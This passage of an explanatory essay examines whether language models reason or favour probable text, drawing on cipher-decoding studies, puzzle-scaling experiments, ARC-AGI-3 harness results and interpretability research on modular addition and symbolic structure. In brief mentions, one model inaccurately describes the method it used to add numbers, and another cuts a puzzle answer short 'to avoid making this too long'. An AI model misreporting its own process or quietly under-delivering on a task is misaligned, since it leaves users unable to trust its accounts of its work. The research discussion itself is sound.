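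Moving a letter back n places gives the same result as moving it forward 26 − n, so a model can use whichever route is shorter. A shift of 25 then takes only one step, while a shift of 13 takes 13, the most of any shift. This makes rot-13 a good test, because a model that counts steps should do worst on it, while one that relies on memory should do best.

GPT-4 showed every pattern except perfect accuracy. Its scores fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, with a jump at 13 (rot-13). On rot-13, it decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. In a regression, the number of places shifted, the frequency of the cipher and the probability of the answer all had significant effects (P < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

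Trouble with the calculation can't explain the errors, because GPT-4's accuracy rose from an average of 32% to nearly 100% when the same sums used numbers instead of letters. Some errors came from mixing up the two routes. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction.

The most informative result compares the steps with the final answer. Each step produces one letter, so the answer should simply be those letters in order. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model that leans towards likely text may write "STAY". The following figures, out of 100 words in each row, come from adding up the counts that Prabhakar and colleagues report:

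| Cipher and type of word | All letters right in the steps | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, probable | 16 | 70 |
| Rot-13, improbable | 16 | 26 |
| Rot-4, probable | 26 | 53 |
| Rot-4, improbable | 21 | 8 |

GPT-4's steps were correct about as often for improbable words as for probable ones. Nearly all of the probability effect arose when it combined the letters into a final answer. In rot-4, it gave the correct answer despite having wrong letters for 34 probable words but only 1 improbable word. It also gave the wrong answer for 14 improbable words despite having the correct letters.

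GPT-4 also repaired 19 of the improbable words in rot-13. A preference for likely text wouldn't produce "xcbrouw", so these repairs support the researchers' suggestion that GPT-4 had a second way to get from the coded word to the answer, through memory of rot-13.

GPT-4 still needed to write out the letters to decode well, even though its final answer often didn't match them. When the prompt was to write an asterisk in place of each letter and only think of the letter, its accuracy fell to about what it was without any steps.

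### o1 and the problem of scores near 100%

GPT-4 had no special training in using reasoning steps, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to use them through reinforcement learning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* repeated many of the 2023 tests on o1-preview, a version from September 2024.

Output probability still affected performance on all four tasks used to test it. On shift ciphers, o1-preview scored 92% when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. GPT-4, tested in 2023 without written steps, scored 51% and 13%. Accuracy was much higher with reasoning training, but the gap between the most and least probable answers was no smaller.

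o1-preview showed no clear effect of task frequency on five tasks, including ciphers, sorting and acronyms. It scored about the same on the common version of each task as on the rare one. But many of these scores were close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. This ceiling effect may have hidden an effect of task frequency, just as a floor effect made Gemini 1.0's cipher scores uninformative.

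Near-perfect scores can hide a large relative difference in error rates. Suppose a model gets 1 letter in 10,000 wrong in rot-13 and 5 in 10,000 wrong in rot-12, the rarer cipher. It will get 99% of 80-letter messages entirely right in rot-13 and 96% in rot-12, and a test with 100 messages could easily miss that difference. If more unusual messages make both error rates ten times higher, the scores fall to 92% and 67%, even though the error rate in rot-12 is still five times that in rot-13.

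McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists of words that all began with *i*, so the first letter no longer determined the order. On these lists, o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they used less probable messages, and the model did better on rot-13 than on rot-12.

They also measured effort by the number of tokens in o1's reasoning, which OpenAI reports even though it hides the reasoning itself from users. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Psychologists use response times similarly, since someone may get 3 × 4 and 17 × 6 right every time but take longer over 17 × 6.

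Second letters may be harder to pick out, so the acronym result is weak evidence about the effect of task frequency. The cipher result is stronger evidence, because rot-12 took many more tokens than rot-13 although it requires no more counting. In the other three pairs of tasks, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens. Improbable answers tended to take more tokens than probable ones on all four tasks in which the researchers varied probability.

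McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could arise whenever the model writes text, including its hidden steps, or that the model might favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible answer. GPT-4 tends to correct its own letters, so the bias could plausibly enter at the final step too, but outsiders can't read o1's steps to check this.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this study on a model from 2025 or 2026. Several generations of models have followed o1-preview, so its percentages don't show how a current model would score. Jiang and Zhai's tests of GPT-5.4 come closest, but they didn't vary the probability of the answer. A repeat would need long, strange messages to keep scores below the ceiling, and it would have to stop the model from running code.

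### Puzzles that grow until models fail

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to make the same problem steadily larger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with four puzzles. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, taking actors and their agents across a river, and restacking blocks.

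The Apple researchers compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answered without long reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well as or better than the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but worse on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero.

The reasoning models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models started to fail. Their reasoning then became shorter, although it was usually still well below the length limit. Token counts therefore measure difficulty only while a model is still making progress. Short reasoning can mean that a problem was easy or that the model gave up on it, and we need the accuracy to tell which.

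Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. In this short comment, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, the main objections were these:

- **Output limits.** At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. In another person's replication, a model had stopped partway "to avoid making this too long".
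- **Unsolvable items.** With six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat for three, the river puzzle has no solution, so the test penalised models for failing at something impossible.
- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

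Shojaee and colleagues replied with a revised version that dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. Neither change affects the main finding, because the failures began on much smaller puzzles. Models struggled with the river puzzle starting at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, and Lawsen agrees that this is well below the token limit.

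Lawsen's remaining explanation, that models choose to stop early, doesn't account for the illegal moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around the 40th of 255, whereas a model that merely stopped early would leave a list of moves that was correct as far as it went.

Occasional random slips don't explain it either. A model that solves 97% of five-disk puzzles and makes errors at a constant rate per move should solve about 78% of eight-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but with eight or more, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were right. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did putting a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt.

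Lawsen's program test is hard to interpret because a model could write the program from memory. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. Lawsen also asked models only to state the method, whereas Shojaee and colleagues asked them to carry it out move by move, and a model may well be good at one task and bad at the other.

One result in the Apple study resembles the effect of task frequency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move river puzzle. The researchers suggest that larger river puzzles are scarce on the web, but they proposed this after seeing the results and didn't measure it. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search.

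### New games that looked like old ones

All the Apple puzzles were well known. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, tried to remove familiarity altogether with a set of video games released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but receives no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games use no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

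The foundation had reason to worry about familiarity. Its two earlier benchmarks used puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. The original puzzles use those colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them or named the benchmark. The foundation believes that keeping the test questions private didn't help enough, because a company can train a model on millions of generated puzzles of the same kind.

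People can solve all the new games in ARC-AGI-3, but every leading model scored below 1% at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both models repeatedly interpreted unfamiliar games as ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted actions as a result.

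In another game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the theory failed on the second level, which depended on matching shapes and pushing. Anyone judging by the first level's score alone would have concluded that Opus 4.7 understood the game.

These errors resemble GPT-4's replies to rot-10, which included Hamlet's speech. When a model can't work out the rules of a game, it guesses based on games that are common in its training text. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* goes further, connecting the mistakes to the view that language models match patterns without understanding. It adds that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make GPT-5.5's mistake. This is plausible, but the article cites no test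 of it.

The evidence has weaknesses. Other AI systems read the attempts first, though a person then checked their findings. GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning under the normal test conditions, so its explanations come from separate runs designed to elicit them. GPT-4's cipher results also showed that a model's final answer may not match its written steps.

### Two scores on one day

The software around the model, called a harness, also mattered. It sends the model each screen, passes on the chosen action and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and the oldest moves once the record grew too long. As a result, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn.

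OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation makes sense and may account for some of the earlier failures. A model that starts afresh on each turn is likely to keep proposing new theories, as GPT-5.5 did. But forgetting doesn't explain why the theories so often involved famous games.

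On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several settings of how much the model reasons, including these:

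| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning under one harness than with maximum reasoning under the other. The network was the same in both cases, so progress between models can't explain the difference, and the score depends on the harness as well as the network.

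Which score to use depends on the question. Comparing models requires scores from the same harness, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defends its standard set-up for this reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

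The higher score seems to be better evidence of what Astra can do, because the Provider Adapter supplies memory and nothing about the games, much like giving a person paper. But a harness can also contain the solution. The Decoder describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. That harness seems to have supplied a strategy for one game, so the score partly measured its builders' understanding. Testing a harness on games its builders haven't seen helps to distinguish one that supplies memory from one that supplies a solution.

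Under the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum reasoning used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It also kept notes on positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand. This would be hard to do if it were treating the games as Breakout or Tetris. The results don't show how Astra acquired the ability. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained it on many similar games, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The foundation calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not artificial general intelligence.

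None of these scores measures the probability effect directly, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't vary how familiar a game looks while keeping its rules the same. A researcher could make two versions of a game whose rules differ from Breakout's, one that looks like Breakout and one that doesn't look like any known game. If a model needed more actions in the version that looks like Breakout, the misleading familiarity would be the likely cause, even if the model completed both.

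### What research mathematics adds

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple study with later results. Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

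These results rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, because a model can't recall the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. They also make it hard to treat the collapse that the Apple researchers observed in 2025 as a permanent limit on reasoning models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two results show that success on one kind of problem can be a poor predictor of success on another, particularly when the harness differs.

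Solved mathematical problems are weak evidence about whether reasoning training has removed the probability effects. A single success doesn't show how many attempts failed or which kinds of answer the model struggled with. Mathematicians can also check a finished proof without knowing how the model found it.

The Bayesian argument gives another reason for caution, because a model could prove new theorems and still make mistakes by favouring likely text. A theorem usually has many acceptable proofs, each of which can be worded in many ways, so a model with this bias can still write a correct one. The bias does the most harm when the only right answer is an unlikely one, as with "chanted".

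Some benchmarks now use easy questions again for this reason. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces 544 elementary prompts that test whether models can answer simple questions, and slight variations of them, every time. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports that leading models made significant progress over six months. To test for the probability effect as well, the benchmark would need pairs of questions that are equally easy to work out, one with a correct answer that people often write and one with a correct answer that they almost never write.

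## Whether looking inside the network settles the matter

A network with one rule for shifting letters and a network with 25 separate letter tables would give the same answers on all the ordinary shift ciphers. A researcher might still tell them apart by disabling the parts of each network that shift letters in rot-3. The first network should then fail at rot-4 as well, because it uses the same parts for both ciphers, while the second should still solve rot-4.

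Researchers can try experiments of this kind on any network whose parameters they have. They can record every internal value while the network runs, and change any of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that neuroscientists can only imagine having such access to a mind. Futrell and Mahowald put more weight on interventions on internal values than on behavioural tests when they argue that language models represent grammatical structure. Some of their critics had objected that a model can match people's behaviour without using the same algorithm.

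### Testing an algorithm by intervention

Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change an internal state and observe how the output changes. They often copy the new state from a run on a different input.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The player sees two pairs of symbols and says whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for AA BB, where the symbols within each pair match, and for AB CD, where they differ within each pair. The answer is no for AA BC. An obvious algorithm compares the symbols within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

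Here is a simplified version of their example. Each symbol x is 0 or 1, and a small network has four internal units:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, u₁ and u₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. u₃ and u₄ do the same for the second pair. The output is |(u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄)|, where 0 means yes and 1 means no. We can test whether u₃ and u₄ hold the result of the second comparison by copying their values from one run into another.

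| Run | First pair | Second pair | u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | No |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| A, with u₃ and u₄ copied from B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |

Both original runs give "no", but the combination gives "yes". This is what the algorithm predicts if both comparisons come out as "same".

Another network could store whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, without separately recording whether the second pair matches. It would give the same answers as the first network on all 16 possible inputs, so no choice of inputs could distinguish the two. The intervention could, because copying this network's stored answer from run B into run A would leave the output at "no".

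Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. It requires a mapping τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and a mapping ω from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if, for every permitted change i,

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i).

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and then running the algorithm with it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for research on how networks work internally, and warns against "just-so" stories that have no connection to how a model works.

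Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the example. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same puzzle, they found no group of units that corresponded to either comparison. They found the algorithm only after rotating the coordinates of a layer, so that each variable was a direction running across many units. Whether researchers find an algorithm therefore depends heavily on how they map its variables onto the network.

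### Addition on a circle

Shifting a letter is modular addition, like adding hours on a clock but with a cycle of 26 instead of 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small Transformer to do modular addition with a cycle of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network soon got every training pair right and did badly on the rest, as a memoriser would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

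Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

1. It represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place it on a circle.
2. It combines the two inputs with formulas from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This adds the angles.
3. It gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

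It does this for five values of k and adds up the scores. A single value would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. With k = 14, for instance, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. With k = 35, another of the five, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

The evidence for this account includes interventions. Removing the five frequencies from the network's calculations reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. According to this account, the network built its general method gradually, but this didn't show in its accuracy, which rose suddenly only later, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

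All of this concerns the algorithm. The researchers already knew the task because they had chosen it, and they could check which function the network computed by running it on every pair.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that other networks learn the same sums by a different method. They worked with numbers that start again after 59. A standard Transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A version that couldn't vary its attention (the mechanism that sets how much each input affects another) used a method they call the Pizza.

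The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 all come to 6, and their halfway points all lie on the line between 3 and 9. The network can therefore get the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the halfway point. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then the centre of the clock whatever the sum, as with 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. The network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

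The two methods can give the same answers but with different degrees of confidence. The score for a correct answer under the Pizza method includes an extra factor,

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|,

so it depends on how far apart the inputs are. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. An outsider who could see a network's scores as well as its answers might therefore have some evidence about the algorithm without opening the network.

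The networks had the same goal and data but used different algorithms, so the goal and data alone don't determine the algorithm. Anderson's framing also includes computational limits, which differed between the networks. The Clock method requires multiplication, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza method needs only absolute values. Someone who knew this could have guessed which network would use which method.

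Whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share a single abstract algorithm. Researchers can also miss an algorithm by using the wrong tools to look for it. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they looked messy because researchers had analysed multiplication with tools for addition, and the networks in fact convert multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

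### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text rather than from thousands of sums in a fixed format. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama 3 (in two sizes), Pythia and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

They first located the parts that matter by replacing each part's state with its state on an unrelated sum, such as 21 + 17. In the smaller Llama 3 model, these parts accounted for 96% of the whole model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. They then looked at individual neurons, the single units in a layer, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

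Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. No such neuron can pick out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68 by itself, but if other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that include 158, their small contributions add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and regard it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

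They classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if its activity overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%. They studied only sums the model got right, with numbers up to about 1,000, so the result describes how the model succeeds within that range.

This finding about the algorithm also bears on which function the model computes. A collection of heuristics could give the right answer for every sum up to 1,000 and still fail where its patterns no longer apply. The Clock method has no such gaps, because it treats all the numbers on the circle alike. Looking inside a model can therefore suggest where to test it next, as can knowing how it was trained.

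In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers using two parallel paths through the network. One path estimated the sum, while the other worked out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, knowing that the total is in the nineties and ends in 5 is enough to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the one.

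The two paths are part of the algorithm and are compatible with the model doing addition. The model's mistaken description of its method shows that asking a model which procedure it follows is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour or looking inside the network. People have written many explanations of carrying, so a model can learn to repeat one without using the method itself.

### Replacing a network's representations with a formula

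*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines how networks that contain only vectors (lists of numbers) manage tasks that seem to need symbols in a definite arrangement. McCoy was also the first author of *Embers of Autoregression*.

The difficulty is order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding together a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get exactly the same representation. One solution, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, is to give each word a vector f, called a filler, and each position a vector r, called a role. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a grid of numbers, written f ⊗ r, that stands for that word in that position. The representation of the whole sentence is

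W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where Σ means adding up the grids for all the words, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the two positions have separate places in the list. Then CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3).

The researchers' method, called DISCOVER, tests whether a network has ended up with representations of this form without anyone designing them in. It has three steps:

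1. The researcher proposes a set of roles, such as first, second and third.
2. A program finds the values of f, r, W and b that bring the formula as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. The researcher puts the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own, and checks whether the network still gives the right output.

They started with small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. The best roles recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list. With these roles, the networks still gave the right output for over 97% of lists on average, in every combination of task and network type. The formula failed when it gave all positions the same role, so it can't fit just anything. But this version worked well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and these networks could sort without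 that information.

Next they studied the vectors that seven language models with public parameters produce for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence. A separate network could learn to reconstruct much of the preceding text from them, but this showed only that the vectors contained the information.

To find out whether a language model uses such structure, they turned to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and six tasks:

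- arithmetic with three small numbers, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- drawing a conclusion from two premises
- working out what a short Python program returns
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing the past tense to the present
- turning statements into questions.

The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the input in every layer, keeping only its vectors for the fixed instructions. Accuracy hardly changed. The largest average gap between GPT-OSS and the version with the formula was 2.36%, in arithmetic. The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". The roles also had to describe the earlier words as well as the current one, which suggests that each word's vector carries information about the words before it.

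Replacing everything at once doesn't show that the parts of the formula correspond to parts of the model, so McCoy and colleagues made targeted edits. To change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, they subtracted the formula's term for 3 in that position and added the term for 8. GPT-OSS should then answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. After another edit, which moved "polite" from the object to the subject, GPT-OSS treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

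A final test checked whether the formula had merely learned a separate code for each word in each position. The researchers left certain combinations out when fitting it, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network had a separate code for each combination, the formula could place the leftover letters only by chance. With three of them, it would be right one time in six. The formula did much better than chance for almost every network, and for GPT-OSS on five of the six tasks.

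Arithmetic was the exception. The edits show that GPT-OSS relies on which number is in which position, but this test gives no good evidence that the model combines numbers and positions systematically.

DISCOVER also doesn't show how the model gets from the representation to the answer. Knowing how GPT-OSS stores −2 + 3 × −4 doesn't tell us whether it then multiplies with a circle, a bag of heuristics or something else. McCoy and colleagues compare their aim to describing a bird's feather without explaining how it grows and, on Marr's view, such a description wouldn't explain how the bird flies either.

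### Symbols and probable text

These results may seem to conflict with *Embers of Autoregression*, which found that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely a sentence was. If a system manipulates symbols, its accuracy shouldn't depend on that.

The two studies may concern different stages of the process, which would reconcile them. A network could represent every letter of "punagrq" in its proper place and still favour "changed" when writing the answer. When GPT-4 decoded words letter by letter, most of the probability effect arose at the last step, after it had written out the letters.

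Another possibility is that the representations themselves are slightly imprecise. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without quite becoming them, a view that Smolensky calls limitivism. Their best evidence is that, in a middle layer of GPT-OSS, the separate network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the model's own vectors at the full stops, but 96% from the formula's cleaner versions. The separate network had learned to decode a structure that the model's vectors only approximated.

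The Bayesian argument requires some uncertainty about the right answer, and imprecise representations could be one source of it. To test this, researchers could use DISCOVER on a model that reverses lists of words, only some of which make ordinary sentences when reversed. If the formula's vectors reduced the gap in accuracy between lists that make sentences and lists that don't, imprecise representations would be part of the cause. If the gap stayed the same, the bias would have to come from a later stage. The six GPT-OSS tasks don't include this comparison.

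The effect of task frequency may have a related explanation. McCoy and colleagues cite *Embers of Autoregression* among many studies in which networks handle new combinations badly. They suggest that a network may develop well-structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. Similarly, a network might have a well-organised way of decoding rot-13 but nothing comparable for rot-12.

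Nobody outside OpenAI can check this in GPT-4 or o1, because the company hasn't released their parameters. These two models provide the best evidence of probability effects, while the evidence of symbolic structure comes from other models.

### Many explanations for one network

The inside of a network, like its behaviour, can fit several algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to examine completely. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true and, separately, whether only the second is.

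The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could perform the task alone. They found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

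Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

These counts exaggerate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two parts of the network as two incompatible explanations. The networks are also tiny, and different methods of computing "exclusive or" can differ only slightly in their consequences. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes this should show why.

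Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. As Geiger and colleagues summarise the assumptions, the network must give the right outputs, have enough room for the algorithm, and lose almost no information from layer to layer.

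The puzzle about pairs shows how this can happen. The rival network stored only the first comparison and the final answer. If the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too, so we can define "the second comparison" as whether the two stored values agree and claim that the rival network has it after all. But an intervention that changes the first comparison and leaves the second alone has to rewrite how the network calculates its final answer, which is a much bigger operation than copying two values.

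One remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers use linear ones, such as the rotation that revealed the two comparisons. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model that stores such a variable in a non-linear way, although small networks sometimes do. DISCOVER has a similar restriction. With roles for first, second and third, its formula implies that replacing the first letter of a list changes the vector by the same amount whatever the other letters are. The program could not fit a network that behaved differently, however long it searched.

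Even so, a good fit doesn't identify the representation exactly. Roles that count from both ends of a list include all the information in those that count from one end, so they also fit a network that only uses roles that count from one end. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that some formula of this type fits.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. If an account of a network lets us predict and control its behaviour, it may not matter that another account does too.

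Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping between the two works, even a contrived one. But they don't think every such claim is a good explanation, because we nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't tried. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, we were wrong about what the child had learned.

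The same standard applies to networks. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which knowing where such variables were in a model helped predict whether it would answer altered versions of a task correctly. For example, one task asked whether a price fell between two numbers, and an altered version gave the price in a different currency. A contrived mapping is unlikely to help with such predictions, because it fits the inputs used to find it and there is no reason to expect it to fit others.

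An account of a network's internals should predict answers that nobody has yet seen. This is the strongest reply to the objection that any account can be made to fit, but it makes internal evidence depend on behaviour again. Testing these predictions can take less work than blind testing, because the account suggests which answers to check.

### What a mechanism is for

Even if researchers found the one correct algorithm for a network, they might still disagree about which task it was solving. Nanda and colleagues' network combines rotations on a circle, a mechanism that would work for adding hours, shifting letters or predicting the next line in a list of sums. The researchers could say that the network was adding because they had decided what its inputs and outputs stood for. Geiger and colleagues likewise assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and derive the meanings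 of the internal states from them.

Errors raise the same problem. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the comparison algorithm except on one pair of different inputs, which it treats as the same. We would naturally say that it makes a mistake there. But a second algorithm, which is the first with an exception added for that pair, fits the network perfectly. By the strict definition, the network implements the second algorithm and makes no mistake.

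This is Kripke's puzzle about quus, applied to the network's internal workings. Geiger and colleagues suggest some reasons to prefer the algorithm without the exception. It is simpler, and attributing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions in general. The larger system may also tend to correct the odd answer, which would make the simpler algorithm the standard the network moves towards.

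Training can supply a reason of that second kind. If developers reward a model for correct decoding, each "changed" in place of "chanted" causes training to adjust the model so that the error becomes less likely. Training it only to continue ordinary English makes no such correction. To decide which description fits, we would have to look at how the network was trained and what people use it for, as well as its circuits.
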